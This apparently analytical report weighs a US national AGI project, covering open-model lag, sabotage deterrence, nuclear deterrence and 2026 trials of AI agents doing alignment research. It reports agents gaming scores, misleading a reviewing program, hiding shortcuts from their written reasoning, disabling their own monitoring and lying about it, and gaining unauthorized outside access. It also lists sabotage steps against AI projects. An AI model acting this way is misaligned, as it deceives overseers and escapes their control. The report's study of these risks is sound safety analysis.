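Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, using a combined index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. If the United States had a lead of either size, a six-month delay would erase it. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag reached nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had since shrunk to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2.

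The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. The strongest claims for Chinese models also tend to come from their makers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes tests published by Moonshot in which its Kimi K3 model generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5.

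These figures compare public models, but an intelligence explosion would begin with models inside the laboratories. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. If American companies finish their models four months before release and Chinese companies one month before, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. If those delays are reversed, the real gap is zero.

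The figures also show how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one, but the plan depends on how long China would take to reach today's American level. China might take longer if its companies rely on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A secret project would sell no outputs to copy, so its lead could grow once it became secret. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead among the open research questions for a national project. Officials deciding whether to spend three months of the lead on safety would want a much better estimate than anyone has now.

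### Whether a project built to win would slow down

Aschenbrenner expects a government project to slow down for safety because it would not have to race other American companies. A three-month lead over China is of little use to a company with an American competitor three weeks behind it. If that company stops, its competitor passes it and the country is no safer. A merged project could choose to use the national lead. Regulation could in principle make all the companies stop together, but in *The Project* Aschenbrenner argues that regulators would be too slow for a situation that changes every week.

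He also distrusts the companies, writing in *Superalignment* that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks the decision to build the next generation of superintelligence will need to be as serious as a decision to launch a military operation, and that a government chain of command is better suited to making it. But he admits that a government project might not be competent.

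The argument about domestic competition shows that a merged project could slow down, but Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also cite the administration's effort in 2025 to dismiss probationary federal employees, which affected most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety. Aschenbrenner does predict that officials will care more once they have seen a frightening system. But he expects the project to start by 2028, while this administration is still in office, and he wants it to go ahead whoever is president.

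A race could also reduce the safety margin the project is meant to create. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to leave less time for alignment and to draw money and researchers away from it. They add that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if it believes America is. In the example, if China responded by racing and cut the lead from three months to two, the project would lose 10 months' worth of alignment research.

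Aschenbrenner's own case against a treaty creates a further difficulty for his plan. He calls an early agreement on safety fanciful, because both governments would know that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind", and each would be tempted to cheat. But if a few months can decide who dominates the world, the leaders of an American project also have a strong reason to keep every month of their lead. His best answer, that a country two years ahead can give up six months with little fear, is sound but does not apply to a lead of three months.

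Uncertainty about the lead makes a slowdown even less likely. If intelligence officers thought China could be one, three or five months behind, a president determined never to lose the lead would delay for one month at most, even if the true lead was five. The evidence of danger would probably be just as unclear. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who have ambiguous alignment results and are considering a three-month delay when they hear that China has stolen the weights. Such leaders could easily persuade themselves that the results were good enough.

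Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under a national project, the same rating they give to lightly regulated private development. They count the project's ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage, but not one large enough to change the rating. Both work for an institute that favours an international halt, so they come to the plan as opponents. They also ask how a project could recognize that its own strategy had become too dangerous, a question Aschenbrenner does not settle.

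One remedy would be to decide, before the race becomes tight, under what conditions to stop. Aschenbrenner suggests something similar for training methods. He wants developers to agree in advance which risky techniques to avoid, and to drop those limits "only if absolutely necessary". That exception leaves the final decision to the project's leaders when they are most afraid of China.

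## "Superintelligence Strategy" on decisive advantage and how a rival would respond

Aschenbrenner expects China to try to steal the project's work, and he would offer China a settlement once an American victory is certain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published four months after the Commission's recommendation, argues that a rival would attack the project before victory was certain. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They accept that the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others, which is why they oppose a national project to build it.

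### How mutual sabotage would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state that alone had superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs", and calls this position a strategic monopoly. A government watching a rival pursue it would expect to be at the rival's mercy if the rival kept control of the system, and both countries might be destroyed if the rival lost control. Since either outcome threatens its survival, the government has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects alignment to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the Commission's Manhattan Project assumes other powers would accept lasting inferiority or a risk of extinction without acting.

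They expect the other powers to act in stages:

1. Spies find out where the rival trains its models, who works there and how far the work has got.
2. Insiders and hackers sabotage the project covertly. They might tamper with the training data or the model weights, or degrade the training run so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
3. If that fails, the attacker turns to cyberattacks that the victim will notice, for example on the cooling systems of a data centre or on the power plants that supply it.
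4. As a last resort, it threatens to bomb the data centres or carries out the threat.
5. It may also threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, as in any other confrontation between great powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other can wreck its project, neither gains by starting one. They think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary and that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff.

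A state could try to escape attack by burying its data centres. The paper estimates that construction would then take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and a rival would have years to interfere before the site opened. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to stay vulnerable, to tell each other in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

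"Superintelligence Strategy" would have the United States keep competing. It also recommends making more AI chips at home, using AI in the armed forces, and keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The paper expresses the hope that if the standoff lasts and AI makes both countries richer, relations will improve enough for states to develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision.

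### What it would take to cancel a nuclear deterrent

The decisive advantage premise is hardest to sustain when rivals have nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that the stakes of the whole AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Fear of retaliation will still limit what the leading state can impose on other nuclear powers unless AI undermines deterrence, in which case the leader could coerce them all.

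Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. An attacker has to destroy or block almost every weapon, since any that got through could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, at least one would survive about one time in ten. This calculation would no longer hold if a single discovery, such as a way to see through the oceans, exposed every submarine at once. People who expect superintelligence to defeat deterrence are in effect assuming that it would lead to discoveries of that kind.

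The political scientist James Fearon argues against that bet in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organization RAND. He thinks even a country without AGI could find ways to counter each part of such an attack.

| What the attacker must do | Fearon's reasons for doubt |
|---|---|
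| Find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons | Decoys multiply the targets, and submarines could move to lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai |
| Destroy them all at about the same time | Thousands of steps must work the first time, with no realistic test |
| Block the missiles that survive | Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can also smuggle bombs in or send them by undersea drone |
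| Disable the command system | The defender can disconnect it from outside networks and use printed code tables, and the damage would probably be temporary |

Such countermeasures have some precedent. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument that it may be impossible for any computer to combine readings from enough sensors to find every weapon, because the defender can always add more decoys.

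The greatest obstacle to a disarming strike may be that it cannot be tested. It happens only once, whereas an air traffic system can improve through years of daily use. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, and he thinks few leaders would see enough to gain from attempting one.

He offers North Korea as evidence that greater wealth doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence either. It has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and it will usually care more about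 its own survival than the other side cares about conquering it.

People who accept the premise can reply that Fearon is judging something he cannot understand. An Aztec commander could have planned well against every weapon he knew and still have had no plan for cannon. Fearon responds that if AGI may do anything physics allows, the debate becomes "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, with endless threats and no defence against any of them. He prefers to look for limits that should apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no enemy can know the choice before the order goes out.

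The reply is still partly persuasive. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* grants that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who examine his claim for Lawfare, are unsure whether he is right. If the intelligence explosion lasted only a few months, a rival could do little to disperse and hide its weapons, although the attacker would also need time to build its sensors and drones.

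If humans cannot judge what superintelligence could do, nobody can assure a president that it would disarm Russia and China. To use the advantage, the president would have to risk American cities on an untested plan. Decisive advantage over nuclear powers is therefore a conjecture, and too weak a basis for a wartime programme. Advantages short of dominance are more likely. Fearon accepts that better targeting or a one-sided lead in cyberwarfare could decide a conventional conflict, and says this might matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example.

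### Gradual advantage through the economy

AGI could also change the balance of power without a wonder weapon. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines this possibility in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) and concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for whichever country built it first. According to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he thinks AGI could raise or lower a country's power through economic growth and productivity, the global flow of information, military strength, political effects at home and abroad, and loss of control. A country has to turn AI capability into each kind of power, and a slow adopter could waste an early lead.

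Fearon explains why that conversion would be slow. If AGI designed an excellent drone swarm, a country would still need factories to build it and officers who knew how to use it. Thousands of small decisions would set people with different interests against one another. He thinks the greatest military effect of AGI may go to the country that uses it to reorganize its defence industry, which depends on good government as much as on good AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies adapt as they fight, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat another great power quickly.

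China seems to be preparing for this slower competition. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese officials and most of China's AI industry care more about building efficient models and putting AI to use than about reaching AGI. Spending plans reflect this difference in priorities. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years.

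A gradual advantage can still last. A country might use AI to raise its income, spend the income on more chips and better AI, and pull further ahead each year. But a rival that could copy its methods cheaply would catch up. RAND has published a framework for telling these cases apart, and warns that a government could either overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate a durable one. Neither case requires a secret crash programme. The policies that help most spread AI through the economy, and a project that restricts access to its best model does little to support them. A rival that falls behind over ten years also has time to respond with its own investment, so it has less reason to attack.

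### Whether a rival would really attack

Even a rival that feared an American monopoly might not be able to prevent one. Barnett and Scher think a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's work and reliably damage it.

A rival can see the data centres easily enough, but would find it harder to know when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American security could prevent it. But the same buildings can run a chatbot or an intelligence explosion, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the RAND collection that outward signs are unlikely to reveal which is happening. Progress also depends on algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. A nuclear test or a missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves in small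 steps, so a government could wait through each of them because none looked decisive, or panic at a false alarm.

The second condition, reliable damage, becomes harder to meet as projects become more resilient. If the Americans keep copies of the model weights at several sites, destroying one data centre would reduce their computing power and delay them, but they would still have the model. A rival might have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would show the defenders where they were vulnerable. Barnett and Scher cite three precedents: Allied sabotage of the Nazi atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do attack dangerous projects, but none of the targets could threaten its attacker with as much destruction as the United States and China can threaten each other with. North Korea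 also built its weapons despite the sabotage.

Better security could even make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A national project that kept spies out could therefore push a frightened rival towards bombing it. Data centres are already military targets; in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

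In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Chinese leaders might let the Americans do the expensive research, then steal the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage something they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

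Mueller nevertheless gives reasons to expect covert sabotage. A cyberattack can cost very little, so it may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If the victim cannot prove who did it, the threat of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. A missile strike is easier to deter because it is expensive and obvious. This suggests that a national project would face constant interference, although that might only delay it.

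The most direct study of open attack is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They set out the conditions that push a state towards preventive war, applied them to AGI and examined three scenarios. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

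That second finding is a problem for supporters of a national project, who usually worry that China might attack before the United States builds AGI. A successful American project would create the situation that Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous, in which the United States might be the attacker. Its leaders would know that China might soon catch up and that their advantage would never be greater. They might still hold back, as the United States did during its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Supporters who count on a lasting monopoly need to explain how the United States would keep it without force.

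American strategists have begun to discuss such force openly. Stokes recommends rehearsing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from getting AGI first. According to 蕃新聞, the options he discussed at an online event in September 2026 ranged from diplomacy and espionage to strikes on Chinese data centres, which he acknowledged could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to attack a nuclear power over what its data centres might do. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets that included the American mainland. Hu has no power to order that and said his purpose was deterrence, but his response suggests that an attack on data centres would be hard to keep limited.

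### Why a bigger prize gives a rival more reason to attack

The decisive advantage premise makes the no-interference premise less plausible. A rival has reason to attack if the resulting drop in the project's chance of success, multiplied by the harm that success would do to the rival, exceeds the harm it expects to suffer from attacking. Suppose that losing some economic ground would do the rival 10 points of harm and permanent subjugation would do 100. These numbers and the others below are invented.

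| Action | Fall in project's chance of success | Expected cost | Harm avoided if defeat costs 10 | Harm avoided if defeat costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 10 percentage points | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Missile strike | 40 percentage points | 30 | 4 | 40 |

If the rival expects only an economic loss, neither attack is worthwhile. If it expects subjugation, both attacks are worthwhile, and the missile strike is slightly better, with a net gain of 10 against 8 for the cyberattack. The two cases differ only in what the rival expects to lose. If better security cut the effect of the cyberattack to 1 percentage point, the cyberattack would avoid only 1 point of harm and leave the rival with a net loss of 1. The missile strike would then be the only worthwhile attack for a rival that feared subjugation.

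Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on this conflict between the premises. Supporters can avoid the conflict if Washington believes in decisive advantage and Beijing does not, which is somewhat plausible given the Chinese scepticism that IAPS describes. But the belief is hard to keep private in a democracy, because supporters have to persuade Congress that the winner will dominate the world, and Chinese officials can read their arguments. President Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

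Leaders' beliefs about AGI can matter more than its actual capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that no superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, frightened leaders could still attack because they think he is wrong. Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to give whoever gets it first a decisive and lasting advantage. Drawing on their work, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks in *Import AI 430* (2025) whether it is safer to explain the power of advanced AI to policymakers or to leave them mostly uninformed, since the explanation itself might make war more likely. Leaving them uninformed is also dangerous, because they would then learn about it in the middle of a crisis.

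A promise of good treatment might calm a rival, but only if the rival believed it. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 theory of why rational states fight. War is costly, so two rational states should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. They may fight anyway if each hides its strength or resolve, or if one cannot commit to keeping the bargain. Delaney thinks both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence.

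Under Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement, nobody could make the United States keep its promises once it had decisive advantage. China would also have the strongest reason to attack shortly before the offer, while its nuclear weapons still protected it from retaliation. An earlier offer would be more credible if it gave China something it could keep, such as inspection rights or a share of the computing power, but each concession would reduce the lead that the project is meant to create.

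Other writers on stability want to reduce the incentive to attack rather than threaten an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. A country that could survive a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to bomb that rival or start a crash programme.

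## Trials of AI doing alignment research

Even if no rival interfered, a national project would still have to align its system, perhaps within a year of the start of an intelligence explosion. Human researchers are too few and too slow for that, so supporters such as Aschenbrenner expect AI systems to do most of the work. Anthropic researchers tested this idea in two trials in 2026. The AI agents beat the human baselines on problems that a computer can score, but neither trial covered research that people have to judge.

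### From Superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

OpenAI adopted the idea as official strategy in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and is a co-author of the first of the two trials.

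The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), proposes using AI labour both to make AI development safer and to measure its risks. His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), makes the fullest case for automation. It compares working out how to build an aligned superintelligence without AI help with first building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then using it to finish the job. Carlsmith argues that building the safe expert-level researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence unaided, since it is a more modest goal. If people could succeed alone, they could therefore also succeed with AI help, and probably sooner.

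This argument compares the routes without showing that either one works. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research has "a real shot", but he lists several ways it could fail. The AI might sabotage its research or hide its ability. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. The developer might not give the work enough time, staff and computing power, and Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to that problem. He therefore still considers restraint on AI capabilities extremely important. A project that races to stay ahead of China gives up some of that restraint, so his case supports automated alignment research much better than racing.

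### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic announced the first trial in April 2026, in *Automated alignment researchers*. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the task, which is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly. The AI doing the research has to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem in 2023.

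The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75 per cent with the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that their individual ideas are better than a person's. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to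 the test.

The gains were less reliable elsewhere. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, but another method worked only on the mathematics. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model already knew. If so, a better set-up might make the method work.

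People still contributed to the result. When the researchers gave each agent a different direction to explore, the agents progressed faster and reached a higher score. Without those directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked, so they didn't need the teacher's labels or the student's abilities. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one submission at a time and watching the score. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

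Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to this problem would help people train AI on work that nobody can score. Calculating their own measure requires correct labels and a comparison model trained on them. People supervising a superhuman system would have no such labels for the hardest questions, so they couldn't tell whether the score was 0.97 or 0.23.

### Repairing ten known failures

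The second trial, in August 2026, was closer to what AI companies do when they align a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten known failures, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score for how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if any one of them did not improve.

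The agents did not see the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is much better evidence of transfer than the first trial produced.

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

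The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human figure is used. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

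Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise on its own, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten runs would show a fall only about once in a thousand times. Some runs started from the same model, so the result is less unlikely than that, but the repairs probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

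The test most relevant to an intelligence explosion used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full process. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the score on the audit used to grade its work. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index. A project that relied on each generation to align the next would have to repeat this step many times, and some of the gaps in ability might be much larger.

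Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents needed a benchmark to improve on, so they could not have worked on a new kind of failure or one too rare for anyone to have measured.

### Why checking is the hard part

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People only had to confirm that the statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis, without trusting Claude or reading every line.

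Nobody can check in this way whether an AI system is aligned, because nobody has formally stated what "aligned" means for a system that will meet situations its makers did not foresee. Developers have to argue from evidence that their systems are aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, one of which is that unnoticed severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade its models. Anthropic supports that claim with experience of earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned ones, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. All of this is relevant, but readers have to judge how strongly it supports the claim. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, for example that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

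Carlsmith separates three kinds of research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | Example | How people check it | Covered by the 2026 trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark | Run the benchmark | Yes |
| Experimental science | Explaining why a model deceives people | Test what the explanation predicts | Only in part |
| Conceptual work | Deciding whether all the evidence makes a system safe to use | Think and argue about it | No |

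He is fairly optimistic about experimental work because scientists have a good record of settling experimental questions. He is more worried about conceptual work, where experts often disagree for decades. A developer deciding whether to build the next generation of superintelligence needs such conceptual work, even if every experiment behind the decision is sound.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI researchers would make more undetected errors in alignment research than people do, and that the errors would be systematic. Training on human approval does not solve this, because people may approve of a convincing mistake. Systematic errors are particularly dangerous when a project relies on many copies of one model. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.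 If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, the chance could remain close to 30 per cent, and their agreement would give false confidence.

The paper discusses two ways that developers could deal with the problem. They could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good conduct carries over to the rest, or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Carlsmith would use automated experimental research to test how well such techniques work. Agents could run thousands of experiments on breaking down judgements, reading a model's internal workings or catching deception, and people could then use the techniques that worked to evaluate conceptual research.

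Carlsmith's plan is sensible because it starts with the work that people can check best. But it must eventually move from questions with known answers to questions without them. An AI that behaved well only when people could check its work would pass every earlier test, and Carlsmith accepts that such an AI could corrupt the evidence. He expects companies to work hard on the checking problem for commercial reasons, since it also affects business plans and cancer research, but he worries that the solutions could come too late in an intelligence explosion.

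People can still follow what the agents do. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect the ideas to become harder to follow. There are already too many methods to review easily. The August trial produced 1,601, which would take one person 40 working weeks at an hour each.

### How well present methods work

Chen and colleagues had a second AI check the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the second AI caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8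 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

A training accident at Google shows how that could happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although much of it came from the model no longer mentioning what it did. Google cites this as an example of why it does not deliberately penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had also put written reasoning under grading pressure "quite a lot". A hurried project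 could easily make the same mistake and take the result for progress.

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's misalignment claims in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied on the company's own internal report, so it is not a thorough audit. An intelligence explosion would quickly remove the limits on capability that reassured them.

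Recent incidents are consistent with that assessment. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. In two cases OpenAI described later that month, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. METR has also investigated how OpenAI agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

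Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases do not show how often agents misbehave, since a company that looks harder will find more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three cases. It found the fourth, from January, only after discovering records that the search had missed. A much wider search, of 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

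Even with the full records, people disagreed about what the incidents meant. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The error and misaligned goals may both have contributed. Automated alignment researchers would also run code in environments that people sometimes set up wrongly, so a project would need systems that behave well despite such errors.

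Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She adds that good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Her objection applies to the August trial, in which the agents' whole task was to raise benchmark scores. The use of a hidden benchmark partly addresses this objection, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

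### How much time the pace of research leaves

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, which is about seven times as fast.

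That does not mean research had become seven times faster, because more computing power also lowers loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong offers an explanation that does not involve AI speeding up AI. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. Broader measures of capability show no matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

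Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if that help has so far only kept progress on its earlier trend.

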